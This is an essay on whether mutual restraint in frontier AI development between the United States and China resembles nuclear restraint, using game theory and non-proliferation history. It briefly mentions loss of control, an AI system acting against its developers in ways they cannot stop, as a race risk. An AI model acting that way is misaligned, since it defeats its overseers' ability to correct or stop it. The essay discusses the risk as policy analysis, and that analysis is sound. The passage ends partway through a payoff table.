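# Why restraint on frontier AI may lack the assurance structure of nuclear restraint

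## Assurance games, prisoner's dilemmas and the claim about AI

In arms control, restraint means that a state does not build a technology it could build, or deliberately slows its development. Many states that have the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons have not built them. Some scholars explain part of that record with the assurance game, a game theory model in which a state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and holds back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same.

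A similar question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, said that the United States and China must pace the technology's development to protect the human race. Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested. Their apparent lack of interest might mean that each wants a mutual slowdown but doubts the other would keep to it, or that neither wants one at all. These cases call for different remedies, and a few simple games help to distinguish them.

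### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a stag hunt in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). The hunters can catch the stag only if each of them stays at his post. Any one of them could catch a passing hare alone, but the others would then lose the stag. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and gave them all the same order of preference. Each state would most like to trap the stag together, which stands for mutual disarmament. Its second choice is to chase the small game while the others stay at their posts, which stands for being armed while they are not. Its third is for everyone to chase the small game, which stands for an arms race with a high risk of war. Its last choice is to stay at its post while another state chases the small game.

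Given that order, a hunter has reason to leave only if he expects someone else to leave. Jervis gives several reasons why he might expect this: another hunter may not understand the situation, may lose control at the sight of the animal, or may doubt a third member of the group. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because the others then have reason to fear that he will leave.

Game theorists write the four outcomes with four letters, which stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Applied to two states and a technology, they give this table of what one state receives:

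| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R | S |
| **State races** | T | P |

In an assurance game R is above T and P is above S, so the best reply to restraint is restraint and the best reply to racing is racing. Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better when p exceeds 2/3. A state that put the probability at 60% would race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

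For any payoffs, the state should hold back when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

and solving for p gives the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which holding back pays, the required trust:

required trust = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls P − S "fear" and T − R "greed". In an assurance game greed is negative, so only fear gives a state a reason to defect. If S falls from 0 to −6 in the example, making it ruinous to hold back alone, the required trust rises from 2/3 to 8/9. If T rises from 3 to 3.9 instead, the required trust rises to about 95%. Two states can therefore both prefer mutual restraint and still need more confidence in each other than rivals are ever likely to have.

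Jervis thought the loss from being exploited, S, contributed most to the problem. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal may chase the rabbit even if he loves venison and deeply trusts his companions. The two sides of the American argument over the hydrogen bomb disagreed about the size of this loss. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that a Soviet lead made catastrophe nearly certain.

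Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) derive the same threshold in terms of mistrust in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. They suppose that a rival may be a "bad type" who takes the hostile action whatever happens. They set R at 1 and P at 0, write g for T and −l for S, and find that peace is possible only if neither side puts the chance of facing a bad type above (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). On this scale, the example above has g = 1/2 and l = 1, so the maximum chance is 1/3, which is one minus the required trust of 2/3.

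In their analysis, passing the formula's threshold makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it, since two well-meaning states that each expect the other to race will both race. Trust must also be mutual. If everybody knows the first state to be well-meaning but the first state doubts the second, the first will race out of fear, and the second will foresee this and race as well.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let one side move first while the other watches. Racing is then less attractive to the first mover, because the rival will see it and race in reply, which brings P and never T. In the example, the first state compares 4p from restraint with a certain 2 from racing, and the trust it needs falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This gain depends on the rival seeing the first move correctly. If the rival mistakes restraint for racing a quarter of the time, the first state again needs 2/3, and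 if mistakes are more frequent, it would do better choosing at the same time as its rival.

### When trust is not enough

If T rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the order becomes T > R > P > S and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, the state gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining itself. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Both states therefore race whatever they expect the other to do, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4. The required-trust formula now gives 2, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, no level of trust is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

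If P also rises to 4.5, the order becomes T, P, R, S, and the game is a deadlock. Both states race, and each does better than it would under mutual restraint.

| Game | Order, best to worst | Example (T, R, P, S) | What could produce mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | R, T, P, S | 3, 4, 2, 0 | Reassurance and verification |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | 5, 4, 2, 0 | Punishment or repeated play |
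| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | 5, 4, 4.5, 0 | Nothing, unless the payoffs change |

In an assurance game, information can be most of what the players need to cooperate. Jervis argued that inspection helps when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, even though inspectors cannot rule out that a peaceful rival will later turn aggressive. He also recommended dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and a single betrayal does the victim little harm.

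Inspection alone does not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its rival is holding back also knows that it can get T by defecting. A common argument about AI, made by Wagman (2026) in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Such confidence is necessary in any of these games, but it is close to sufficient only if R is above T. Wagman's proposal accordingly adds enforceable brakes to its shared warning signs.

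Enforcement works by changing the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone lowers T in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 back to 3, which restores the original assurance game. Repetition can have a similar effect without an enforcer. Suppose both states hold back each year until one of them races, after which both race for good. The state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it gains nothing overall by cheating if it values next year's payoffs at a third or more of this year's. This works only if the states can detect cheating reasonably well and there are later rounds in which to respond. A race that one side could win permanently in a single round would fail the second condition.

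In a deadlock, diplomats have nothing to trade unless someone first makes racing less attractive. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from a similar position. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the deadlock example, a penalty of 1.5 on all racing would lower T to 3.5 and P to 3, producing an assurance game, though a demanding one, with a required trust of 6/7. Jervis, however, expected such pressure to fail in the short run, and over time to convince the target that it faces an aggressor, unless the coercing state could make mutual racing the target's worst outcome.

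If mutual racing is the worst outcome (P falls below S) but each state still prefers winning alone to mutual restraint (T stays above R), the states are playing chicken. In that game, two drivers head for each other, and each wants to avoid a crash but hopes the other will swerve. The prospect of a shared catastrophe is therefore not enough to create a stag hunt, which also requires each state to prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.

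### The security dilemma

The payoffs come from somewhere, and for arms Jervis traced them largely to the security dilemma: many of the steps by which a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy strong enough for that was a threat to any state with a coast or with trade. (Some authors use "security dilemma" for situations with prisoner's dilemma payoffs; Acemoglu and Wolitzky keep it for the assurance game.)

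In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. When taking territory is easier than holding it, the state that arms alone gains more and the state that stays unarmed loses more, so T rises and S falls. The second is distinguishability, which for Jervis meant whether outsiders can tell weapons that protect a state from weapons that let it attack. More broadly, it is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military or forbidden use from its permitted use. When they can tell the difference, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and an agreement can specify what it bans.

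Jervis combined the two variables to get four worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. He saw a near example in Europe before 1914. If defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, the security dilemma remains in a milder form, which he took to be the usual condition in history. If attack has the advantage but outsiders can recognise offensive weapons, peaceful states at least get a warning. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart. He placed in this world a nuclear balance in which each superpower relied on missile submarines the other could not find, because each could then threaten retaliation without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

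States' beliefs about a technology matter as much as its engineering. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage in 1914, yet governments had planned for quick offensive victories and acted accordingly. Beliefs also matter when a civilian technology has a military use. Jervis observed that states were more alarmed by a rival's railway when it had no commercial value and so could only be meant for war. A railway that also carried freight was much weaker evidence of the rival's intentions.

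### The claim and the kinds of restraint it covers

The claim about AI is that the United States, China and any other rivals at the frontier lack the payoffs that, on the assurance account, sustain nuclear restraint. Four reasons support it. First, AI development brings interim returns, commercial and scientific gains that arrive well before any decisive system, and these raise T and P whatever happens to security. Second, no event in AI clearly corresponds to a first nuclear weapon, so a state would find it hard to define what its rival must not do and to notice in time that the rival had done it. Third, private firms build the technology, so a government that wants restraint must impose it on companies with payoffs of their own. Fourth, the first developer may gain so much over the second that T rises and S falls. The opposing argument is that racing risks loss of control, meaning an AI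 system that acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. If a state expects to lose control even when it wins the race, T drops below R and the game becomes a stag hunt again.

Which game the states are playing depends heavily on what they would be holding back from. The mildest form of restraint is a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow their rate of advance, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects experts' assessments of the commitments that he and other company leaders made. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes the case for talks on pacing between the two governments, beginning with how to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Pacing comes nearest to Jervis's series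 of small bargains, since a state that slows for some months while its rival does not loses only those months. It also tends to preserve the existing ranking, which suits the leader better than the follower. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American calls for a slowdown as one more attempt to contain China. If Beijing shares that view, the same proposal could be an assurance game for Washington and deadlock for Beijing.

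A moratorium would go further, stopping all frontier development for some period. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the United States could not have one without losing its competitive edge to China. That is a claim about S, the payoff from stopping alone, and it leaves open what would happen if China stopped too. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum with the same omission, on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone and both built, but not the case in which neither did, and recommended building. An analysis that omits R, the payoff when both sides hold back, will recommend racing in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

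The most selective form is a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a ban could leave today's products and many of their successors on the market, so it might sacrifice fewer interim returns than a moratorium. The ranking of payoffs would then depend almost entirely on what a government expects from superintelligence. A government will put T far above R if it expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. But if it expects nobody to be able to control the system, it will put T at or near the bottom, and would have reason to hold back even if it didn't trust its rival at all.

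## How far nuclear restraint has rested on assurance

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) cites an estimate that by the mid-1990s about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Most of them had not built any, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Nearly all other states belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

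An assurance game would account for much of this. Each state would prefer a region without nuclear weapons, and the inspectors would give it enough confidence in its neighbours to forgo weapons of its own. But in the best-known strategic reading of the treaty, states rank the outcomes differently.

### Sagan's collective-action account

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compares three explanations of why states build nuclear weapons or refrain: security, domestic politics and norms. According to the security explanation, which he criticises, a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in another way, and gives it up when the threat recedes. South Africa is the usual example. It assembled six bombs in the 1980s, when Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, and destroyed them in 1991, after the Cubans had agreed to leave and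 the Cold War had ended.

On this view, the NPT solves a collective-action problem. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but expects that if it built a bomb, its neighbours would build their own in response. It will therefore refrain "if, and only if, its neighbors remain non-nuclear". The treaty makes each state more confident that its neighbours will remain non-nuclear, or at least promises it some warning of a breakout, a rush from permitted activity to a forbidden capability.

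A state that would most like to be the only nuclear power prefers arming alone (T) to mutual restraint (R), so in any single year it faces a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt. It holds back because it does not expect a nuclear monopoly to last long.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the speed of the rival's answer. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, as the payoffs for each year, and suppose that a state values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. It can arm now, or it can wait and arm only if its rival does. A state that arms against a waiting rival has a monopoly for n years, until the rival catches up, and after that both get P. As weighted yearly averages, the payoffs from arming alone and from waiting alone are

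T* = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)T + 0.9ⁿP

S* = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)S + 0.9ⁿP.

If both wait, each gets R, and if both arm at once, each gets P.

| Years of monopoly (n) | T* | R | P | S* | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 4 | 2 | 1.80 | 11% |
| 4 | 3.03 | 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 42% |
| 10 | 3.95 | 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 97% |
| 11 | 4.06 | 4 | 2 | 0.63 | None is enough |

Two states that face a prisoner's dilemma every year are in an assurance game over the long run if the first to get nuclear weapons would have only a short monopoly. They are in a prisoner's dilemma over the long run too if the monopoly would last eleven years, or if the first state could use a monopoly of any length to stop its rival from ever catching up. The assurance in Sagan's account therefore depends on how fast a rival can respond, and it would disappear for a technology that gave the leader a long or permanent lead.

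Conditional restraint of this kind is also common outside the nuclear field. Kaplow (2014) describes a bargain at the core of many agreements, from arms control to trade, in which states give something up in exchange for similar restraint by the others. When each state's compliance depends on that of the rest, and nobody can be sure of it, news about how well states are complying overall becomes important.

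### Warning, response and outside help

Nuclear weapons programmes are slow, which helps a rival respond in time. In 1963 American intelligence agencies thought India, which already had an advanced nuclear energy programme, was four to five years away from a test. A rival that learns of a weapons programme early can start its own, look for an ally or bomb the plants.

Bas and Coe model the last of these responses. One state invests in a weapons programme while another watches it through imperfect intelligence and attacks only if a weapon seems imminent. The threat of attack makes a monopoly less likely and so lowers the expected value of T. But the outcome also depends on when the programme makes progress and when the other state finds out, so in the model the first state can get a bomb before the other expects it, and the other can start a preventive war by mistake.

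Warning has often failed in practice. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, recounts that Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The programme employed seven thousand people, and Western inspectors missed it for nearly a decade, although Iraq was a member of the NPT. South Africa, then outside the treaty, kept its six bombs disassembled at a secret site.

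Sweden is one of the clearest examples of a state that made its restraint conditional. Verdier reports that in 1963 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons rather quickly but had no desire to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Even here, much of the assurance came from a third party. West Germany relied on American protection, and the United States had a strong say in whether it would ever have a bomb.

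Allied protection can keep a state from arming even when its rival has already armed, because it raises S. In the earlier assurance game, a guarantee that raises S from 0 to 1 reduces the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2, and one that raises S to 2 reduces it to zero. The state can then remain unarmed regardless of what its rival does, as long as it trusts its ally. Japan, South Korea and West Germany all went without nuclear weapons despite having nuclear-armed adversaries. Norway dropped the nuclear option once it was in NATO, while Sweden, outside the alliance, kept a weapons programme until 1972.

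Guarantees also gave the protector leverage. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction. It also promised to keep its military presence, and the sale fell through. Taiwan had a similar experience in 1975–76.

Verdier tested how some of these influences affected the rate at which states ratified the NPT, in a sample of up to 157 countries. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71%, leaving aside the Latin American countries of the Rio Pact, which tended to ratify late. An enduring rivalry with another state lowered the rate by 41%. States were also quicker to ratify when their neighbours had done so, as conditional restraint would predict, but this result was only weakly significant. Ratification is an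 imperfect measure of restraint, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea ratified the treaty and then cheated.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the closest example of two rivals reassuring each other. In the 1970s both had active nuclear programmes that could eventually have produced weapons, and both stayed out of the NPT, which they regarded as discriminatory. Each secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb.

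Argentina and Brazil built up confidence in small steps. Argentina gave the Brazilian president advance notice in 1983 of its public announcement that it had learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. The countries' presidents then visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1990 the two countries jointly renounced nuclear weapons, and in 1991 they created an inspection agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

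Under ABACC, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check facilities in each other's countries. They compare what they find with each country's declarations of its nuclear material. The IAEA joined the arrangement through a further agreement in December 1991, so neither country has to rely on its neighbour's word or on its own inspectors alone. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, several years after they opened their plants to each other.

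This closely resembles Jervis's advice to use inspection and split a large bargain into small ones. It also shows that rivals can inspect each other without a superior power to force them. It is less clear how much the inspections caused the restraint.

Argentina and Brazil had not fought since 1828, and proponents of the security explanation say they came to recognise that neither fundamentally threatened the other. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." If his view was typical, Brazil would have gained little from being the only one with a bomb and lost little from going without, so it could hold back with very little trust in Argentina. But his navy was running a secret enrichment project at the time, officially to develop fuel for submarines,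 and Argentina had reason to wonder about it.

Sagan prefers a domestic explanation and calls Solingen's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) the best analysis of the case. Threats did not fall much in the 1980s. Argentina had just lost the Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power. If the security explanation were right, that defeat should have made Argentina want a bomb more. But civilian leaders had replaced military ones, with support from banks, exporting firms and monetary agencies that wanted access to world markets and disliked expensive state projects. The new leaders had less use for the nuclear programmes, which had served the armed forces and the atomic bureaucracies.

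The dates fit Solingen's account better. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the joint inspections came six years after that. Domestic politics had probably already lowered T in both countries, and ABACC then let each see that the other had changed. The inspections were still useful because the enrichment plants remained and neither civilian government fully controlled its armed forces. In 1990 the Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug as a nuclear test site.

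### India and Pakistan

Pakistan offered nuclear restraint several times on the condition that India reciprocate. In 1979 it proposed that the two countries join the NPT together and inspect each other's facilities, and in 1987 it proposed a bilateral test ban. India declined. It also had to consider China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. A deal with Pakistan would have left India without a deterrent against China. China's own arsenal was a response to the United States and later the Soviet Union, so assurances between India and Pakistan alone could not settle a rivalry that involved all five states.

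Pakistan risked little by making the offers if it expected India to refuse, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done if India had accepted. Pakistan started its nuclear programme after India defeated it in the 1971 war, and India's 1974 test gave it a further reason to continue. Both countries tested weapons openly in May 1998.

India's decisions are hard to explain by rivalry alone. Sagan points out that it neither started a crash programme after the Chinese test nor consistently sought a nuclear guarantee from another power. Officials argued for ten years. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb partly because of the cost, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and said he could deliver it in eighteen months. Shastri allowed preparatory work on a "peaceful" explosion, but Bhabha's successor stopped it.

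Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test on the advice of a small circle of aides and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister two days before. Gandhi was facing recession, riots and a rail strike at the time, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan concedes that this does not prove a domestic motive, since Gandhi never explained the decision. But if the gains from testing were votes and prestige, no Pakistani promise could have removed them.

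### Restraint without a restrained rival

If restraint depends on assurance, a state should arm once its rival has armed, unless someone else protects it. Etel Solingen, replying to reviewers of a book on nuclear decisions, objected to balance-of-power theories because there were "too many anomalies of insecure states forgoing nuclear weapons". Of the states that abstained while an adversary had the bomb, Japan and South Korea are the easiest to explain, because they had American guarantees. Egypt is harder to explain. It fought Israel in 1973, when Israel very probably already had nuclear weapons, and it ratified the NPT in 1981 although Israel never joined. American diplomacy, including reassurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region, may have helped, but Egypt had no alliance comparable to Japan's.

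South Africa also disarmed without any matching step by a rival. Sagan doubts that its programme even began as a response to a threat. The nuclear and mining industries wanted explosives for civil engineering, and preliminary research started in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines. Engineers tested a scale model of the device in May 1974, more than a year before Cuban troops intervened in Angola.

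The end of South Africa's programme raises similar doubts. In September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, President F. W. de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs. His government destroyed the weapons and burned the records before it let in international inspectors. Sagan takes this as a sign that the government feared leaving a bomb to the African National Congress or to white extremists. If so, South Africa gave up its weapons because of who might control them at home, and the restraint of other states had little to do with it.

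Another group of explanations centres on the great powers. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce the states that would not give up the bomb willingly. The two powers could do so only because most states complied voluntarily. In a review of the paper in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Julia Macdonald explains that the willing majority preferred non-proliferation to a world full of nuclear states. That preference ranks mutual restraint (R) above mutual armament (P), as do both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. It does not show that these states would have turned down a bomb that only they could have.

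Verdier's theory leaves trust between neighbours with no work to do at all. He lets z stand for how much is at stake between two rivals and c for the cost of a bomb. If one state arms alone, it gets z − c and the other gets −z. If both refrain, each gets 0, and if both arm, each gets −c. Arming therefore pays z − c more than holding back when the rival refrains, and also z − c more when the rival arms:

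T − R = (z − c) − 0 = z − c

P − S = −c − (−z) = z − c.

When z is greater than c, a state wants to arm whatever it believes about its rival. The superpowers can stop it only with rewards and penalties that make up the difference between z and c.

He divides states into three groups by how much they have at stake. The treaty's ordinary benefits and penalties are enough for states with little at stake, such as Mexico or Senegal. States with more at stake, such as South Korea, also need a guarantee or a threat. Persuading those with the most at stake, India, Israel and Pakistan among them, would require too much, so the superpowers leave them outside the treaty and penalise them.

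The model assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so it cannot be evidence that the states were in one. Rivals' slower ratification is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but rivals in an assurance game would also hesitate. The slowdown in ratification between 1977 and 1991 is better evidence for enforcement. In that period, the countries that sold nuclear fuel and technology stopped coordinating their export controls, and states ratified at about half the rate of other years. The change in export controls affected states in every region, whereas it is hard to see why they would all have lost trust in their neighbours at the same time.

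On this evidence, assurance explains a minority of cases well, such as Sweden and the last stage of the Argentine–Brazilian rapprochement. Elsewhere, restraint came mostly from protection, coercion and domestic politics. The treaty's inspections still matter, because a superpower also needs to know which states to reward and which to punish.

### The superpowers and the first bomb

Most of these states were deciding whether to acquire a weapon that others already had, and a stronger state could protect or punish many of them. The United States and China are at the frontier of AI, and no stronger state can protect or punish them. Their position is closer to that of the major powers of the 1940s, which did not hold back before the first bomb was built.

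According to Sagan, none of the main belligerents in the Second World War was certain that a nuclear weapon was possible, but each knew that others might be working on one. He regards the fear that others might build a bomb as the main reason for the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese programmes. However, fear of Germany cannot fully explain the Manhattan Project, which continued after American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the United States was also thinking of Japan, and some of its officials were thinking of the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because the German threat had gone.

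The first serious attempt at mutual restraint came in June 1946, after the United States had built the first bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect all other nuclear activity. No state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

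Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a ban and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and controls would come afterwards.

Each side's proposal put the early risk on the other side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and the inspectors' surveys might have shown American bombers where to strike. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In the game's terms, each government feared that it would receive the payoff S during the transition.

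This bargain was also hard to divide into small equal steps, because the United States would give up bombs and the Soviet Union would give up secrecy. If the agreement collapsed, the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had already seen, while the United States would rearm first because its scientists would still know how to build a bomb. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

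Better sequencing might not have secured an agreement. According to a report that Sagan quotes, Stalin told his weapons scientists in August 1945 that Hiroshima had shaken the world and "The balance has been destroyed". He wanted a Soviet bomb in the shortest possible time. If he preferred a world with two nuclear powers to one in which only the Americans knew how to make a bomb, he ranked mutual armament (P) above mutual restraint (R). That would have meant deadlock on the Soviet side, which no schedule of inspections could resolve.

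The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it gave the United States less leverage than some American officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more manageable in negotiations, but the foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 ended without agreement. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, which the Western powers overcame with an airlift. The monopoly may have deterred worse Soviet actions, but this is hard to prove. The arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the United States was unwilling to start another war to preserve its lead.

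American planners did not know how long the lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, expected another country to catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. With the illustrative payoffs above, a state that accepted Bush and Conant's estimate would be in an assurance game, with a required trust of at most 42%, while a state that accepted Groves's estimate would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

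### Why limits came after the arsenals

In 1963 the two superpowers agreed to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but they did not limit their main nuclear forces until 1972. That year they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. By then each had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that the other could not destroy in a first strike.

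With these secure arsenals, a few hundred extra missiles would no longer let either side win a war, so cheating gained little and T fell. A side that was cheated and fell slightly behind would not be defenceless, so S rose. Both changes reduced the trust that restraint required. Satellites also helped, because each side could count the other's silos without sending in inspectors. And unlike in 1946, the two sides had similar things to trade.

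The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, uses the same change to explain superpower cooperation against proliferation. He thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too much attention to proliferation itself. Through the 1950s the United States was willing to share some control of nuclear weapons with its European allies, because it cared more about strengthening NATO than about stopping the spread of the bomb. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war started by an ally became far more dangerous, and Washington reversed those priorities. Nuti therefore sees the superpowers' collusion as a result of their mutual vulnerability.

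Even so, the limits of the 1970s were modest. The interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile. Large reductions came only with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, when relations between the two governments had improved greatly. The superpowers thus capped their competition after both had got what they most wanted from it. Their record gives little support to the idea that rivals in AI will stop before they reach the capability they are competing for.

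### The treaty in 2026

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published a month earlier, warned of a three-way arms race with China and argued that the whole non-proliferation regime had historically depended on superpower cooperation. Bell (2023) argues in *The End of Inhibition?* that American pressure on would-be nuclear states helped keep proliferation slow, but that a less favourable balance of power and polarised domestic politics have weakened that pressure. If restraint rested mainly on protection and coercion, these losses are more serious than a decline in trust between neighbours would be.

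The members of the NPT meet every five years or so to review it. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest meeting ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. One important obstacle was a sentence in the final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States had insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

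The damage may be smaller than the conference's failure suggests. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and neither breakdown led to an exodus from the treaty. Members in New York still expressed general support for the treaty. Six months later, however, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

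The Iranian case poses problems for the assurance account on both sides. The IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, which gives its neighbours reason to doubt its restraint. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that were under international inspection. A government in a similar position might conclude that accepting inspectors does not protect it, and that S is lower than it had thought.

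Some states still openly tie their restraint to a rival's. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In January 2023 Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, said his country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew worse. Both statements imply that arming alongside a rival (P) is better than being the only one to hold back (S), as the assurance game requires. But they were also aimed at Washington, which both countries look to for protection. South Korea has so far held back, although North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006.

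## A model in which the AI race can be either game

Writers on the AI race disagree about which game it is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out a model in which the race can be either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The model covers the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks.

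### A single decision

Two states each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that shifts resources away from reducing risk. One of them develops AGI first and receives A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the state at baseline comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

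If either state accelerates, both bear a cost c when AGI arrives. It stands for the added risk of catastrophe, whether from loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers. Staying at baseline counts as restraint, which gives these payoffs:

| Payoff | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R (both hold back) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 7.0 |
| T (races alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.2 |
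| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5.0 |
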